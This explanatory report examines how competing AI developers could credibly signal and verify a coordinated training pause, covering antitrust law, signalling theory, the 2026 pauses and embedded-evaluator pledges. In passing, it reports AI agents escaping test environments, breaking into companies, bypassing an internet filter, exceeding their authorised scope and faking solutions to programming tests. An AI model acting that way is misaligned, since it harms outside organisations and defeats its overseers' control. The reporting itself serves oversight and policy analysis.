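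Developers that mean to act alone can easily end up making an agreement, though. OpenAI's charter says that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. Felstead thinks that OpenAI could probably stop competing on its own, but the other project would presumably have to consent to its help, and the two might then have an unlawful agreement. A public conditional commitment is also risky because it can look like an offer. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, whose chief executive had used an investor call to set out terms for ending a price war with its main rival. If A announced "We will pause if B does", that would be uncomfortably similar to what the Valassis executive did. A would be safer announcing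 what it will do regardless of B, but this gives B less reason to follow.

A court might also apply the rule of reason to a pause. Courts have sometimes declined to condemn an arrangement automatically when they had little experience with its type, or when a product required some cooperation between competitors. Felstead suggests that an independent auditor with objective tests would help developers make this argument. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* finds an arguable case for a professional body, comparable to the American Medical Association, whose ethical standards forbid members to build unsafe AI. To qualify, the standards would have to correct a market failure and not directly affect price or output. A ban on careless engineering might qualify, but a two-month halt to all runs above T directly restricts output.

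Safety may not count as a justification even under the rule of reason. The National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people not party to any transaction.

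Official guidance would reduce the uncertainty. The Department of Justice and the FTC had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors until 2024. By June 2026 they had opened a public inquiry into the subject, and several respondents asked them to protect cooperation between AI developers on safety. The agencies could use new guidelines to explain when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason, but states and private plaintiffs could still sue.

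A statute would solve more of the problem. If the law required developers to stop at certain capability thresholds, a developer that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with its rivals. A and B could then send their notices and confirmations to a regulator. In June 2026, Felstead thought a statute was the cleanest solution but saw no sign that one was imminent.

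## Judging whether a statement or an action shows intent

A developer that wants to avoid an unlawful agreement with its rivals can announce a pause on its own and let them decide how to respond. Suppose developer A announces, signs and logs the statement "We will pause training runs above threshold T until 1 March." Developer B knows what A said, but has to decide whether A means it before stopping its own runs. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, points out that credible signals would benefit competitors too, because they would not have to cut corners to keep up if they knew that others were taking precautions.

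### When talk alone is informative

Leaving aside any penalty for breaking it, A's announcement is cheap talk, a statement that costs nothing to make and binds nobody. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject the view that such statements are worthless. The listener acts on them, and if a misinformed listener's mistake also hurts the speaker, the speaker has a reason to tell the truth. They suggest two tests for a stated plan:

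1. Does A want B to believe the statement only if it is true? If so, the statement is *self-signaling*.
2. If B believes it, will A then want to do what it said? If so, the statement is *self-committing*.

A's statement "We will report security incidents through channel 1" passes both tests if A and B care only about using the same channel. A would gain nothing by sending B to the wrong one.

Often the parties' interests overlap only partly. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a speaker can then make only broad statements believably, and that these must get broader as the interests diverge. Suppose A has scored the danger of a new training method from 0 to 100. B can't see the score, considers every score equally likely, and wants to slow its own work in proportion to it. A would like B to slow down as if the score were 10 points higher. If A reports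 an exact number, B will subtract 10, so A will add another 10, and so on until B can learn nothing from the number.

A can still credibly say "low" for scores below 30 and "high" for the rest. B acts on the average of each range, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". If the true score is 20, A wants B to act on 30. Since 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is, A does best by honestly saying "low". If the score is 40, A wants B to act on 50 and honestly says "high". In this model, A could credibly use five grades if it wanted to exaggerate by only 2 points, but B would learn nothing from A's statements if A wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more.

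### When A gains from B's pause whatever A does

The game theorist Robert Aumann described a harder case in 1990. The table below uses his payoffs and treats a pause as the risky choice, which has the highest payoff if both developers make it. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B pauses | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| A carries on | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

A does better if B pauses, whether A itself pauses (9 rather than 0) or carries on (8 rather than 7). It would therefore say "I will pause" even if it intended to carry on. The statement is self-committing, since A would rather pause if it expected B to do so, but it is not self-signaling. Aumann concluded that B learns nothing from it about what A will do. Farrell and Rabin found his argument strong but suspected that talk would help anyway.

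Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this with 252 people in Barcelona, nearly all students. They played ten rounds for small sums, each time with an anonymous partner. In the main version, one player in each pair marked on a slip of paper which option they intended to choose, and then both players chose. The senders announced the risky option 95% of the time, and both players took it in 86% of pairs, compared with 16% without messages.

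The order of events mattered. When senders had to choose before writing their message, and receivers knew this, both players took the risky option in 38% of pairs. Results varied widely between groups and, by Charness's most cautious statistical test, did not differ significantly from results without messages. An announcement drafted after A's board fixed the training schedule may therefore deserve less weight.

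In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) found much stronger support for Aumann among 160 volunteers in Manchester. When both players typed an announcement at the same time, the share of pairs in which both took the risky option rose from 5.5% to only 18.5%. In a comparison game, where a player who chose the safe option did not care what the other did, the share rose from 2% to 70%. But when Charness reran the Manchester payoffs with a single written message, both players took the risky option in 84% of pairs. He suggested several possible reasons for the difference, including the number of messages, the use of paper and the choice of students, but did not settle on one. The difference is therefore weak evidence that one developer should announce first instead of both announcing at once.

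Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. He changed only one reward from one of his earlier games, raising the payoff for not cooperating with a player who cooperates from 80 to 120. Senders still promised to cooperate 79% of the time, but kept only about a tenth of those promises. Both players cooperated in 2 of 90 pairs.

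How much a developer would gain by training while its rivals pause therefore matters a great deal. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the developers' position to the second game. In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic calls the incentive to "defect quietly" enormous (quoted in Goldstein, 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). If that is right, B should give little weight to A's words alone. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* supports this conclusion. The experiment found that messages were more effective than observations of players' past choices in games whose payoffs made the messages credible, and less effective in the other games.

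### How much a signal has to cost

A costly signal is an act that a party intending to break its promise would find too expensive. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in the 1970s to explain how education can reveal a worker's ability, and *Signaling Games* (2007) lists his model among the earliest work on the subject. Let V be what A gains if B believes its promise. A signal separates sincere developers from insincere ones if

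cost to a sincere developer ≤ V < cost to an insincere developer

Suppose V is $100 million. A offers outside customers a lease until 1 March on the chips it would need for a run above T, under a contract A cannot cancel. If A intends to pause, the lease costs it $20 million, because it could have earned slightly more by using the chips for smaller jobs. If A intends to train in secret, it will have to find replacement chips at short notice, which costs $300 million. Only a sincere A would sign the lease, so B can believe that A intends to pause.

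A high cost isn't enough by itself to show intent. A $50 million advertising campaign about safety costs sincere and insincere developers the same, and both would pay for it to gain $100 million. If it cost $150 million, neither would. Leasing out a quarter of its chips wouldn't show that A is sincere either, because an insincere A could replace them for $75 million, which is less than the $100 million it would gain.

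The rule is harder to satisfy when an insincere developer has more to gain. If A could take the lead while B stood still, B's trust might be worth $400 million to A. A would then sign the lease, pay $300 million for other chips and train in secret. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes the same difficulty between states, in examining how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. An aggressive government could feign restraint until it had a decisive advantage, so a signal would be convincing only if it required giving up more than that advantage is worth.

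Most actions are only partial evidence that a developer is sincere. Suppose B starts out 50% sure that A is sincere, and thinks that 90% of sincere developers would take a certain step but only 30% of insincere ones would. After seeing A take it, B should be 75% sure (0.45/0.60). That is below the 80% needed to justify a pause in the earlier example, where a developer lost 4 by pausing alone and gained 1 if both paused. If only 20% of insincere developers would take the step, B would be 82% sure and could pause.

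### Costs paid now and costs paid later

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for a government to make a signal costly. The government can *sink costs* by paying immediately, as when it mobilises troops, or *tie its hands* by ensuring that it will suffer later if it doesn't follow through. For example, a leader who makes a public threat may lose support at home by backing down. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and on average they do better by tying their hands, but this creates a greater risk of war.

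Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more. The examples in this table are for developer A.

| | A pays either way | The final cost depends on whether A keeps its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sunk costs: A builds a testing laboratory | Reducible costs: A pays a deposit, and gets it back if it keeps the promise |
| Paid later | Installment costs: A pays for inspections every year | Tied hands: A pays a penalty if it breaks the promise |

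In Quek's experiments, all four types of cost made a signal more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low.

Sunk costs look like the weakest of the four kinds of costly signal for showing that developer A intends to keep a promise to pause. A spends the same amount whether or not it is sincere, so the spending distinguishes a sincere A from an insincere one only if the sincere A has more to gain from developer B's trust. An insincere A may well have more to gain, because it plans to train while B pauses. Penalties and deposits are better because a developer that keeps its promise avoids the penalty or gets its deposit back.

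Deposits work only if somebody can detect cheating. If a developer would gain $400 million by breaking its promise and has a one-in-two chance of getting caught, the deposit has to exceed $800 million. With a one-in-ten chance, it has to exceed $4 billion.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four types to AI in 2023 and counted public commitments to test models as a way of tying hands. Such a commitment constrains A only to the extent that its audience would punish A for breaking it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States benefited. A's investors might be just as forgiving if A broke a promise to B and took the lead.

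Patell and Guest also point out that most signalling models assume a state's intentions don't change, although its leaders can be replaced or change their minds. A company can likewise replace its chief executive or find restraint less attractive once it is ahead, so a promise that was sincere when made may no longer reflect the company's intentions a few months later.

A real act can also combine these types of signal. Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) notes that mobilising troops costs money now and makes victory more likely if war comes. In Slantchev's model, unlike Fearon's, governments sometimes bluff.

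### Evidence that is hard to fake

The political scientist Robert Jervis drew a different distinction, between signals and indices, in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). A *signal* gets its meaning from an understanding between the parties, and a liar can send it as easily as an honest person. An *index* is behaviour that observers believe is tied to what somebody can do or intends to do, so it provides some evidence in itself. A's announcement is a signal in this narrower sense, while a fall in electricity use at A's largest data centre or a cancelled chip order is an index.

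*Signaling Games* describes an extreme case, the verifiable information game, in which each type of player has a message that no other type can send. Few indices are that reliable. Once A knows that B is watching one data centre, A can move its training to another. A may also cancel a chip order only because it is short of money. An index is most useful when A doesn't know that B is watching it, or can't change it without giving up the training.

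### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies, including the model site Hugging Face. On 18 August it announced that it had paused for two weeks some of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) used to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

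OpenAI lost time and perhaps some revenue because of the pause, but any delay was probably short, since AFP reported that the company began rolling out its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. The break-in is enough to explain the pause. Even a developer with no interest in a joint slowdown would want to stop its agents from attacking anyone else, if only to avoid lawsuits. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause training. Competitors couldn't observe the pause directly and had to rely on OpenAI's account of it.

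By 25 September, OpenAI had stopped one training run and announced that it would also pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident of its additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to 20 September, when an agent in training got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

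This was a stronger signal than the August pause because it had no end date and OpenAI gave up a product launch. Outsiders could also see that the product hadn't appeared, though they couldn't see whether training had stopped. But the incidents could again explain the decision on their own. A model that exceeds its authority is a liability to its owner, so OpenAI might have shelved it even if it had no competitors. B can conclude that OpenAI will stop work when its own systems misbehave, but not that OpenAI would stop because B had stopped.

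Anthropic's pause was narrower. On 31 August, the company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as the Anadolu Agency reported. Like OpenAI, it had its own problem to fix. The pause presumably slowed some of its research, but it could still train in other environments. Outsiders who worked on the evaluations may have noticed that they stopped, but rivals could not check whether the training environments were paused.

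### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pause commitment is easier to observe, because anyone can compare the old and new texts. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported that under the new version, which took effect on 24 February, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

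The change somewhat damaged Anthropic's reputation for caution, and it has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic may have wanted to keep training in a close race, or it may have decided that it should not leave in place a promise it no longer expected to keep. Either way, the statement is fairly believable, because a developer that still intended to pause alone would have had little reason to invite criticism by saying otherwise.

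The old promise would have bound Anthropic if the consequences of withdrawing it had been too severe. Anthropic evidently found them acceptable, so B should assume that a similar promise from any developer may last only until the next revision. A promise with a fixed end date and a penalty for early withdrawal would be more reassuring.

### Two readings of the calls to slow down

Anthropic and OpenAI may have been sincere when they called for a slowdown in summer 2026, but only willing to slow down if others do too, because each may expect to lose its position if it slows down alone. Goldstein takes Anthropic's warning seriously and thinks the company has understated both the risks and the obstacles. He notes that Anthropic never mentions China when it discusses arms control, and he thinks a global pause is unachievable without China. Altman told reporters in July that he had talked with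 White House officials about the need to pace development, and said pacing was probably "in everyone's interest".

Critics think the calls are self-serving. In *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, ControlAI, which campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of using vague language to please opposing audiences without committing to anything. It points out that OpenAI's Sam Altman asked Congress for regulation in 2023, but the company warned in 2025 that regulation would weaken the United States against China. When CNN asked Jack Clark whether Anthropic wanted the industry to slow or pause, he began by saying that the company had built powerful technology and was "going to keep building it."

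Clark's answer fits either reading, because a developer that would pause only if its rivals did will keep building until they agree. The calls also fit both readings. A developer gives up little by making them and gains from a rival's slowdown whether or not it means to slow down itself, so they fail Farrell and Rabin's first test.

ControlAI has a better point about vagueness. A developer that intends to pause if others do would give up little by naming a computing threshold, a date and the rivals that must also pause, while an insincere developer that did so would find it harder to back out later. But precise terms also look more like an offer to competitors, so some of the vagueness may come from antitrust lawyers.

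A developer's next actions should distinguish the two readings more clearly. A developer that wants to pause with its rivals has a reason to spend money on making that possible, for instance by building tools to verify a pause or by admitting embedded evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to do in September. If it only wants credit for the idea, it is better off leaving the conditions for a pause unmet.

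## Agreeing on what a signal means

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff. By November, critics were accusing OpenAI of backing away from its pledge. Everyone agreed that its chief executive had made the pledge, but they disagreed about what "employee-like access" means. This kind of dispute can arise even between honest developers that want the same outcome.

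### Lewis's signalling game

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis studied how signals get their meaning. In the simplest version of his signalling game, a sender learns which of two states the world is in and sends one of two signals. A receiver, who sees only the signal, picks one of two acts. Each act is right in one state and wrong in the other. Both players want the receiver to choose correctly, so the sender has no reason to lie.

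Suppose developer A puts a green or a red mark on its website every Monday to show whether it has stopped its large training runs. Developer B sees the mark and either holds its own large runs or carries on. Both want B to hold exactly when A has stopped. Two opposite codes achieve this:

| | A has stopped | A is still training | B's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code 1 | A posts green | A posts red | Holds on green, carries on on red |
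| Code 2 | A posts red | A posts green | Holds on red, carries on on green |

Code 1 is natural if green means "all clear", and code 2 is natural if green means "running". If A uses code 1 and B assumes code 2, B does the wrong thing every week.

A has four possible strategies, because it can also post green every week or red every week. B has four too, because it can also ignore the mark and always hold or always carry on. If the two states are equally likely, B is always right in two of the 16 combinations, always wrong in two, and right half the time in the other 12.

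Both codes work perfectly, so A and B can't choose between them by thinking harder about their interests. Lewis described three ways to settle the choice: explicit agreement, precedent, and salience (one option stands out). The code then becomes a convention, roughly a regularity that everyone follows, expects others to follow, and wants to follow as long as the others do.

Precedent can produce a convention without any central authority. In *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions* (2015), Centola and Baronchelli had groups of 24 to 96 people play an online naming game for up to 40 rounds. Each round, the program showed each pair of players a photograph of a face. They won a little money if they typed the same name, and otherwise lost a little and saw each other's answer. When players met a new random partner each round, one name took over after a few rounds and practically everyone used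 it. When each player met only the same four others, different names survived in different parts of the group.

The leading AI developers all deal with each other, like the players in the groups that agreed on one name. But those players saw every mismatch immediately, whereas A and B could use "pause" in two different senses for months before either noticed. They would therefore be unwise to wait for a convention to form.

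### The pledges of September 2026

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess models and their training processes. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and unilaterally. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that evaluators with employee-like access were a good idea and his company would have them too.

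The phrase doesn't specify what evaluators may see, because a salesperson and the engineer in charge of a training run are both employees but see very different things. Ordinary employees also can't usually publish what they learn at work, so the phrase doesn't establish what evaluators may publish. The companies addressed publication separately. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence".

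Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what information embedded evaluators should have or how they should report their findings. The two companies therefore still had to define the evaluation they had promised.

Negotiations with evaluators soon exposed the gap. According to unnamed sources in The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. The companies worried that reports would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information.

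### What each company granted

On 15 October, Anthropic announced its terms for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The comparison finally indicated which employees Anthropic had in mind, but it applied only to METR. Anthropic was setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish.

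On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the organisations receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and its monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

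Critics soon argued that this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She added that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

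Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of Apollo's terms, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds some limits on its access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes how Anthropic expects its staff to treat METR. The two arrangements compare as follows:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
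| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Systems and data | Internal tools roughly like those of the risk assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, code, training data and monitoring systems, for agreed claims and periods |
| Staff interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks | OpenAI selects the employees. Apollo can suggest others, but must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with them |
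| Internal messages | Announced terms don't single these out, so access depends on what the risk assessment teams can read | No access to Slack, according to Von Arx |
| Right to publish | METR needs no approval for its findings on risks, incidents and practices | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, but can use what employees told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
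| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR can challenge in public | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

The biggest difference is in conversations with staff. An Anthropic engineer with a worry can take it straight to METR. An OpenAI engineer who isn't on the approved list can approach Apollo, but Apollo has to tell OpenAI before discussing the worry with the engineer in any depth. This rule will probably discourage the engineers who most want to talk privately.

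Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and can request statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally.

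The critics are right about the wording. Someone who needs permission to talk to most colleagues and can't read the company's messages doesn't have access like an employee's in any ordinary sense. OpenAI is right that there are no standards, but there were none when Altman made the pledge either. The purpose of the access also supports the critics. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as wanting evaluators to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. A team limited to agreed claims, models and periods can test those claims thoroughly, but is less likely to find a problem that nobody listed.

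This doesn't yet show that OpenAI has broken its promise. Altman's reported pledge has no deadline, and OpenAI calls the four agreements a first phase. Mowshowitz thinks the terms don't meet the pledge but hopes they are a step towards it. OpenAI has linked the programme to the White House accord, which calls for an outside auditor but not employee-like access. The programme may therefore satisfy the accord but fall short of Altman's pledge.

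Anthropic doesn't give METR everything its own researchers have either, since it withholds details of model architecture. It also chose its risk assessment teams as the comparison a month after making the promise. Other developers now have two precedents to follow, and OpenAI's terms are less demanding. If most developers copy OpenAI's terms, "employee-like access" may come to mean access to selected data and approved employees. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) repeated the phrase and proposed including embedded evaluators in legislation. A statute could define the phrase for every developer it covers.

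### What counts as capabilities compute

Developers that promise to slow down would still serve customers and do safety research, so they need a technical definition that distinguishes this work from capabilities compute, the computing work that helps make AI models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) counts all computing work that improves capabilities at all as capabilities compute, even if it also improves safety. The table applies the paper's categories to some common projects.

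| Project | Capabilities compute? |
|---|---|
| Training a more capable model | Yes |
| Experiments to improve algorithms or data | Yes |
| Generating or filtering training data | Yes |
| Running internal coding agents that help with these projects | Yes |
| Answering customers' requests | No, unless the developer trains on the results |
| Running classifiers that look for misuse | No |
| Safety research with minimal effects on capabilities | No |

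Dean and Larsen say a crisp definition is hard to give because there are many edge cases. Suppose a developer studies how to stop its model from cheating on programming tests. This is safety research, but a model that solves the problem instead of faking a solution is also a better programmer. If any positive effect on capabilities is enough, the compute used for the study counts as capabilities compute. But Dean and Larsen also define non-capabilities research as having "minimal capabilities externalities", or side effects, so a study with a small side effect could fit either category.

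Sometimes nobody can classify a project correctly when it starts. A safety team may set out to understand how a model works internally and discover a cheaper way to train it. A conversation with a customer may also become capabilities work weeks later, when the developer trains on it. In an example by Dean and Larsen, such conversations take up 2% of a company's computing work. If the company counts them as capabilities work, that category's share rises from 64% to 66%.

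Dean and Larsen think the exact boundary matters little as long as developers can't use supposedly non-capabilities compute for work that greatly improves capabilities. This is sensible if outsiders only want to know whether a company has substantially slowed down. But if B has promised to keep capabilities compute below 20% on condition that A does the same, a few borderline projects could determine whether each has kept its promise. Dean and Larsen also warn that misclassification can happen without explicit deception. A manager whose safety project needs more chips has a reason to overlook its benefits for capabilities.

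### Testing whether two developers agree

A and B can check whether they understand a definition in the same way by applying it separately to the same projects. Suppose each classifies 100 short project descriptions, with these results:

| | B: capabilities | B: not capabilities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: capabilities | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| A: not capabilities | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

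They agree on 80 projects, but some of this agreement could be luck. Each assigned 70% of the projects to capabilities. If they had done so at random, both would have chosen "capabilities" for 49% of projects (0.7 × 0.7) and "not capabilities" for 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so they would have agreed on 58% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

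A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. At 0.52, the agreement between A and B is just over half of the way from chance to perfect. This counts as "moderate" on a widely used but arbitrary scale, but it is rather low for a definition that will decide whether a developer has broken a commitment.

The raw 80% agreement can be even more misleading. Suppose A and B had each put 90 projects under capabilities and never agreed that a project belonged outside that category. They would still have agreed on 80 projects, but chance agreement would have been 82%, giving a kappa of about −0.11.

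But kappa doesn't show whether one side is more lenient. In the original test, A and B both reported 70 capabilities projects, so their totals alone would have suggested complete agreement. If A had instead classified all 20 disputed projects as capabilities and B had classified none that way, A would have reported 80 and B only 60. Kappa would have risen slightly, to about 0.55, even though B was now clearly more lenient. A and B should therefore publish the whole table. They should also compare the projects by size, because a single disputed training run may use more computing power than the other 99 projects combined.

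A and B can use old or invented projects to avoid revealing current research. The descriptions shouldn't identify the developer, because each has a reason to be lenient with its own projects. A and B can then discuss the 20 disagreements, revise the definition and test it on 100 new projects. They shouldn't read much into a small improvement, because with 100 projects a measured kappa of 0.52 is compatible with a true value from about 0.34 to 0.71.

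### The ABM Treaty and Agreed Statement D

Arms control negotiators have long tried to settle the meaning of their terms in advance. On 26 May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles. The delegations also initialled seven Agreed Statements on how to interpret it. Some were precise, such as Statement C, which required each country's two permitted sites to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart.

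The treaty also provided for a Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments could privately discuss compliance and ambiguous cases. This sometimes worked well. In 1978, the commission produced an agreed explanation of "tested in an ABM mode", a phrase the negotiators had left undefined.

Agreed Statement D caused much more trouble. It concerned future defences "based on other physical principles", such as lasers. If either side created such systems, the two governments would discuss specific limits on them and agree on any amendments. In 1983, President Reagan started the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme of research on missile defences, including weapons in space. Article V of the treaty banned the development, testing and deployment of space-based defences. But in October 1985 the administration announced a new interpretation, supported by a legal argument from Abraham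 Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser.

- On the narrow reading, Article V banned space-based defences of every kind, including lasers. Statement D covered new technology only in the fixed, land-based systems that the treaty allowed.
- On the broad reading, the treaty covered only the technology of 1972, because it defined an ABM system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Only Statement D applied to lasers, and it restricted their deployment. The United States could therefore develop and test them in space.

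Both sides were interpreting the same signed text. The Soviet government rejected the broad reading, as did Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators. The administration insisted that the broad reading was legally correct but said it would keep its programme within the narrow one for the time being. Senator Sam Nunn studied the secret negotiating record and concluded in 1987 that it didn't support the broad reading. Congress then restricted funding for tests that would have relied on the broad reading, and the Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow one in 1993.

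The commission could not settle the dispute because it could decide only what both governments accepted. The secrecy of the negotiating record made it harder for outsiders to judge who was right. The negotiators might have prevented the dispute by agreeing in writing on how the treaty applied to one example, such as a laser that a country tests in orbit but never deploys, but they might instead have found that they disagreed and ended up without a treaty. Vague wording can make an agreement possible, but the parties may have to resolve their disagreement later, when one of them already has a programme to defend.

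Precise numbers didn't prevent every dispute either. Statement F limited the power of certain large radars but exempted those for tracking objects in space. When the United States objected to a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in the 1980s, the Soviet government claimed the radar was for tracking objects in space, but admitted in 1989 that it violated the treaty. Developers could have the same problem if their definition of capabilities compute depends on a project's purpose, because each developer would describe the purpose of its own projects.

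### Dated definitions and worked test cases

A and B should attach a dated definition of each important term to their promises and record the definitions in their logs, because a term's meaning can change while its name stays the same. Anyone who relies on a promise about "Level 3" needs to know which version applies. When Obsolete asked Anthropic in May 2025 about its dropped promise to define AI Safety Level 4 in advance, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision that had changed how the levels work.

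Worked test cases can expose differences that a definition hides. For their promise to hold training runs above size T from 1 January to 1 March, A and B could separately answer these questions and then compare their answers:

1. On 1 January, a run has used 0.9T and will exceed T if it continues. Does it have to stop?
2. A developer trains a model with 0.9T in January and trains the same model with another 0.9T in February. Is this one run?
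3. A customer uses a developer's chips for a run of 2T. Does the promise cover it?

One useful test of what "employee-like access" means is whether an evaluator can discuss an incident that managers have kept quiet, after an engineer messages the evaluator about it, before telling the company. Anthropic's terms for METR suggest that the evaluator can, while Apollo's terms at OpenAI require Apollo to involve the company first unless the engineer is on the approved list. If Amodei and Altman had answered this question in September, they would have learned then whether they were promising the same thing.

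Developers can use some definitions that others have written. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and disclose redactions and limits on access. A developer could adopt this list or state publicly which items it rejects.

### Changing a definition and settling disputes

Definitions will sometimes need to change, especially when new training methods appear. A and B could require 60 days' notice of any change and keep the old definition in force during that period, so that B has time to object or withdraw if it thinks A's new definition is too weak. A should also say which test cases would have different answers under the new definition, because a small change in wording can have large effects that are easy to miss.

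A and B also need a way to settle disputes they can't resolve themselves. Each could appoint one member of a panel, and those two could choose a third, as parties often do in commercial arbitration. The panel would have to decide within, say, 14 days, and until then both developers would follow the stricter reading. This might needlessly delay a developer's work for two weeks, but otherwise a developer could finish a disputed run before the panel decided whether to allow it. The panel should publish its reasons and add each decision to the list of test cases.

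## Checking a promise against records of computing work

Once developers A and B agree on what counts as capabilities compute, each has to find out how much of it the other is using. A's tamper-evident log can't show this reliably, because its proofs stay valid even if A logs a training run as safety research or leaves the run out. B has to compare the log with evidence that A can't make up by writing a log entry, such as the number of chips A owns or the result of repeating some of A's computing work.

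### Publishing how a company uses its chips

In their November 2026 proposal, Dean and Larsen set out a procedure with four steps:

1. The company logs every workload, meaning every job that its AI chips run, with the number of GPU-hours it took. (A GPU is the usual type of AI chip, and one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour.)
2. It classifies each workload as capabilities or non-capabilities work and adds up the GPU-hours.
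3. It publishes the split, for instance every two weeks.
4. An outside auditor verifies the published figures.

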